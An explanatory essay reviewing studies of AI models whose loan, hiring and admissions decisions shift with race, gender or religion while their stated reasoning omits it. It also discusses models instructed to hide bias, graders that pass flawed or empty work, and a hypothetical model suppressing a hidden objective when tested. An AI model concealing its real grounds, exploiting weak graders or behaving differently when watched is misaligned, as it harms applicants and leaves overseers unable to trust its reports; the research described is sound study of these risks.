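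In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions. When it approved one version and rejected the other, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues call an influence unstated if it is cited in less than 30% of such cases. Their published figures imply that the decision changed in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs, about 221 in favour of the minority religion and 129 against it. McNemar's test on these counts gives a statistic of about 24, which means that so large an imbalance would be very unlikely by chance.

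The 129 are a reason not to read too much into any one pair. The researchers used a setting that lets a model answer the same question differently each time, so some decisions would have flipped whatever the sentence said. The difference of 92 is strong evidence that religion changed some of the results, but it doesn't show which applicants were affected.

### One fact, two readings

When a decision flipped, the model often described the same fact in opposite ways, as in these three examples from Arcuschin and colleagues.

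| What changed | The same fact in both versions | Reasoning when the model rejected | Reasoning when the model approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion, in a loan application | The ratio of debt to income | An insurmountable concern | Outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness |
| "Caucasian" or "African American", in a loan application | A janitor's income of $156,564 | "Exceptionally high for a janitor", so possibly fraudulent | A "strong income level" |
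| Christopher or Christina, in a university application | An SAT score of 1130 | A "significant hurdle" | Perhaps not an accurate reflection of her potential |

A careful loan officer might reasonably ask how a janitor earns so much, and another might reasonably note that he can afford the repayments. The salary is odd because the loan applications were synthetic. The model rejected the version with a white applicant and approved the version with a Black one. A reviewer who saw only the rejection would find a sensible concern about a correctly recorded fact. An input check would confirm the income, and the problem would appear only when someone compared the two versions.

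### How large are the effects?

Arcuschin and colleagues report 52 unstated effects, which average 3.4 percentage points and range from 1.5 to 6. Some of these effects overlap, because the researchers often tested one trait in several ways. For gender in hiring, they swapped pronouns in one test and first names in another. The 95% confidence intervals are probably too wide, because the method used to calculate them treats the two versions being compared as unrelated samples. McNemar's test is therefore the better guide, even though about a third of the intervals include zero, which would normally make those effects doubtful.

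Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial effect favoured minority applicants. Some models also favoured loan applicants who wrote formally or had good English, and one favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions and leave open whether a given shift is unfair. An employer might reasonably value a second language, but a bank would find it harder to justify favouring formal writing.

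Models openly stated many other influences, including how close an applicant lived to the job and whether they had international experience. Grok was the most open, mentioning one race-related feature in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The researchers count that as mentioning the feature, so their list leaves out any case in which a model called race irrelevant but was influenced by it anyway, which would mislead a reviewer more than silence would.

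### Hiring with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger gaps when they made a hiring test more realistic. In simple tests, telling the model not to discriminate had almost eliminated differences by race and gender. The researchers kept that instruction and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates for otherwise identical candidates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, again in favour of Black and female candidates.

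The details interacted unpredictably. With Meta's description added, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, then returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. The language about diversity on Meta's careers page was a possible cause, but removing it hardly changed the results.

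Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned either trait. Removing names wouldn't have solved the problem either, because on anonymised résumés, models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over members of groups from Georgetown and Emory.

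Karvonen and Marks then tried to correct the models from the inside. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over examples with white applicants and over examples with Black applicants. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, that tracks race. Let *v* be the model's internal state as it reads a résumé, let *v*·*u* be its position along that direction, and let *m* be the midpoint between the two groups. The correction replaces *v* with

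*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*

If white applicants average 3 along this direction and Black applicants average 5, the correction sets every résumé's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the internal state unchanged. The correction does the same for gender along a second direction.

In four models with publicly available internals, this correction usually cut the gaps to under one point and always to under 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The researchers had found the racial direction using separate, invented scenarios, yet the correction also removed most of the gap between the colleges, which is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and acted on it. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet normally couldn't make this correction, because it has no access to the model's internals.

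### Newer models

Later tests suggest that bias has shrunk in some models, at least in simple settings. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. A 2023 model favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 models released since, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

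A model can treat two groups equally on average and still make some decisions that depend on the applicant's name. In each of the newer models, changing the name changed the decision in at least 547 pairs (about 2%), and in one model it did so in 15%. When these changes cancel out, a comparison of the two groups shows no difference, even though some applicants would have lost an interview because of their names.

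Studies from late 2026 found different results for different models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four models for hiring and found 29 significant differences between groups in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, but none in the other three. For the same surgeon's résumé, Nemotron gave a typical score of 78 with a Hispanic man's name and 85 with a South Asian woman's. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The choice between asking for a rating and asking for a ranking affected the results about as much as the applicants' names did.

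These results don't show that newer models' explanations include more of the grounds for their decisions. Gao and colleagues, for instance, required a one-word answer without reasoning. Their test also gave few details about the employer, and Karvonen and Marks found that such details can bring back a bias that doesn't appear in simple tests.

### Omission and concealment

A model may leave something out of its reasoning without concealing it. Concealment would mean that the model detected the influence of religion and omitted it to keep reviewers from noticing. Neither Arcuschin and colleagues nor Karvonen and Marks tested for that, and their results don't show intent. Karvonen and Marks suggest, more simply, that screening a résumé takes so little step-by-step reasoning that a model can easily produce a plausible justification that omits what tipped the decision.

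What a developer should do depends on whether the model is omitting its reasons or concealing them. Asking the model to consider its reasons more carefully might help with omission, but a model that is concealing them might respond by hiding them better.

Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. Using paired applications, they detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and identified the direction correctly every time. The method can therefore detect deliberately hidden bias too, provided the model treats test applications like real ones.

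### Checkers that approve flawed work

A company could have another program check a model's work instead of relying on the model's reasons. Developers already do this on a large scale, using automated graders to compare and train AI systems. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited such graders, including 82 from Agents' Last Exam, a demanding set of tasks for AI systems. They counted a grader as defective only after running an actual piece of work that it judged wrongly, and found 27 of the 82 defective.

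One of these graders compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction was assigned to, so it gave full marks to work that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another, for a statistical study of survival times, searched the submitted program for five patterns of text but never ran it, and it passed a program that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. In a separate set of 146 airline and banking tasks, a system could get full marks on 23 by doing nothing.

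The auditors designed work to expose such faults, so 27 of 82 doesn't measure how often ordinary work gets a wrong grade. The faults matter most when developers train a system on the grades, because training then rewards whatever passes. A stricter grader isn't always better, though. When Zhang and colleagues had AI systems write new graders, the graders' most common mistake was rejecting correct work. On one set of tasks, graders produced by the researchers' own method accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions.

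An AI system can also act as the reviewer. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, using dossiers meant to prove that a computer network had been set up correctly. They took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each. One version used an outdated reading, much as Nora's bank might use a record from before she paid off her car. The others attributed a reading to the wrong command, included a reading that a later one contradicted, or presented a summary as raw data.

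Two AI verifiers accepted all 30 dossiers, including the 24 that had been altered. A simple rule-based program accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected the 24 altered ones. The comparison favours the program, because the researchers wrote it to detect exactly the four faults in the altered dossiers, and it would miss any others. The verifiers were also fairly small models. Still, a company that knows exactly what would make a dossier unacceptable has good reason to write that as a rule instead of trusting an AI verifier to notice it.

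### Which requirements can a program settle?

That advice works only if someone can tell which requirements a rule can capture. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) asked whether AI models can do this for regulators' requirements. A fixed check can settle whether a company kept its logs for 24 months, but judging whether a disclosure is adequate takes interpretation. Many requirements contain both kinds of condition. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can compare the dates but can't settle which conflicts are material.

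Rhodes broke the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, into 231 conditions. According to the study's reference answers, a fixed check could settle 153 of them, and the other 78 needed judgment. Four AI models sorted the same conditions. Their answers matched almost perfectly on simple test cases, but at least one model's answer differed from the others on 65% of the AI Act conditions. GPT-4o classified only 41 of the 231 conditions as suitable for a fixed check, while Llama classified 145 as suitable.

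No model was consistently the most cautious. On 73 conditions from the rules of an AI system that handles credit, GPT-4o became the most likely to accept a fixed check as sufficient, and it misclassified 71% of the conditions that needed judgment. One rule forbade the system to record a customer's consent unless the customer had explicitly given it. A program could easily read the consent field in the file, but the system fills in that field itself, so the program would confirm only that the system had recorded consent.

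For the official texts, it helped to keep only the conditions that all four models classified as suitable for a fixed check, and 97% of those choices were right. But this method found only about a fifth of the conditions that a program could have settled. On the credit system's rules, the models tended to make the same mistakes, and only 83% of their unanimous choices were right.

Rhodes also tried writing the checks and keeping those whose results matched an AI judge's. Matching the judge was a poor sign that a condition needed no judgment, since the check might just reproduce the judge's opinion. The paper overstates this result by saying that the share of suitable conditions did not change as agreement rose. The share ranged unevenly from 56% to 79%, so agreement and suitability may have been weakly connected.

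The reference answers came partly from an AI model too, so the error rates are less certain than the disagreements, which don't depend on those answers. The four models were also fairly old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later misclassified 92% of the credit system's judgment conditions, more than any of the four did.

### What tests of behaviour can establish

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a more general objection to checking AI systems from the outside. A *behavioural test* gives a system inputs and examines its outputs. Suppose one model has a hidden objective that it suppresses whenever it is tested, and another has no such objective. Both produce the same test results, so no number of these tests can distinguish them. The argument resembles Wang's proof about calibration, in which two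 worlds look identical to anyone who can't see the true outcomes.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now want assurances of this kind. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, including the AI Act and California's SB 53, and compared the evidence each one seems to assume with what independent testers can get. They found gaps in all seven of their main examples. That finding depends heavily on how the texts are interpreted, because a law can require a company to assess and document a risk without requiring proof that the risk is absent. They also checked only four of the 21 against the official text.

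They propose adding evidence from inside the model. They would have developers show, for example, that a simple formula can read a safety-relevant property from the model's internal numbers, and that disabling the relevant parts changes the model's behaviour. They admit that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are similarly cautious about audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. They define four levels of assurance, and only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

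For decisions about loans and jobs, the case against behavioural tests is much weaker. Arcuschin and colleagues found unstated influences by changing applications and comparing the results, without access to any model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are enough for claims about bias. An employer can discover that a model treats Christopher and Christina differently without knowing whether it has a hidden objective.

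Such tests require someone to think of the right feature. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan test five times on one model, they found a gender effect every time but an effect of English proficiency only four times. A single test that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that nothing else matters. The tests also take hundreds or thousands of applications and repeated access to the system, which a bank has but an applicant like Nora doesn't.
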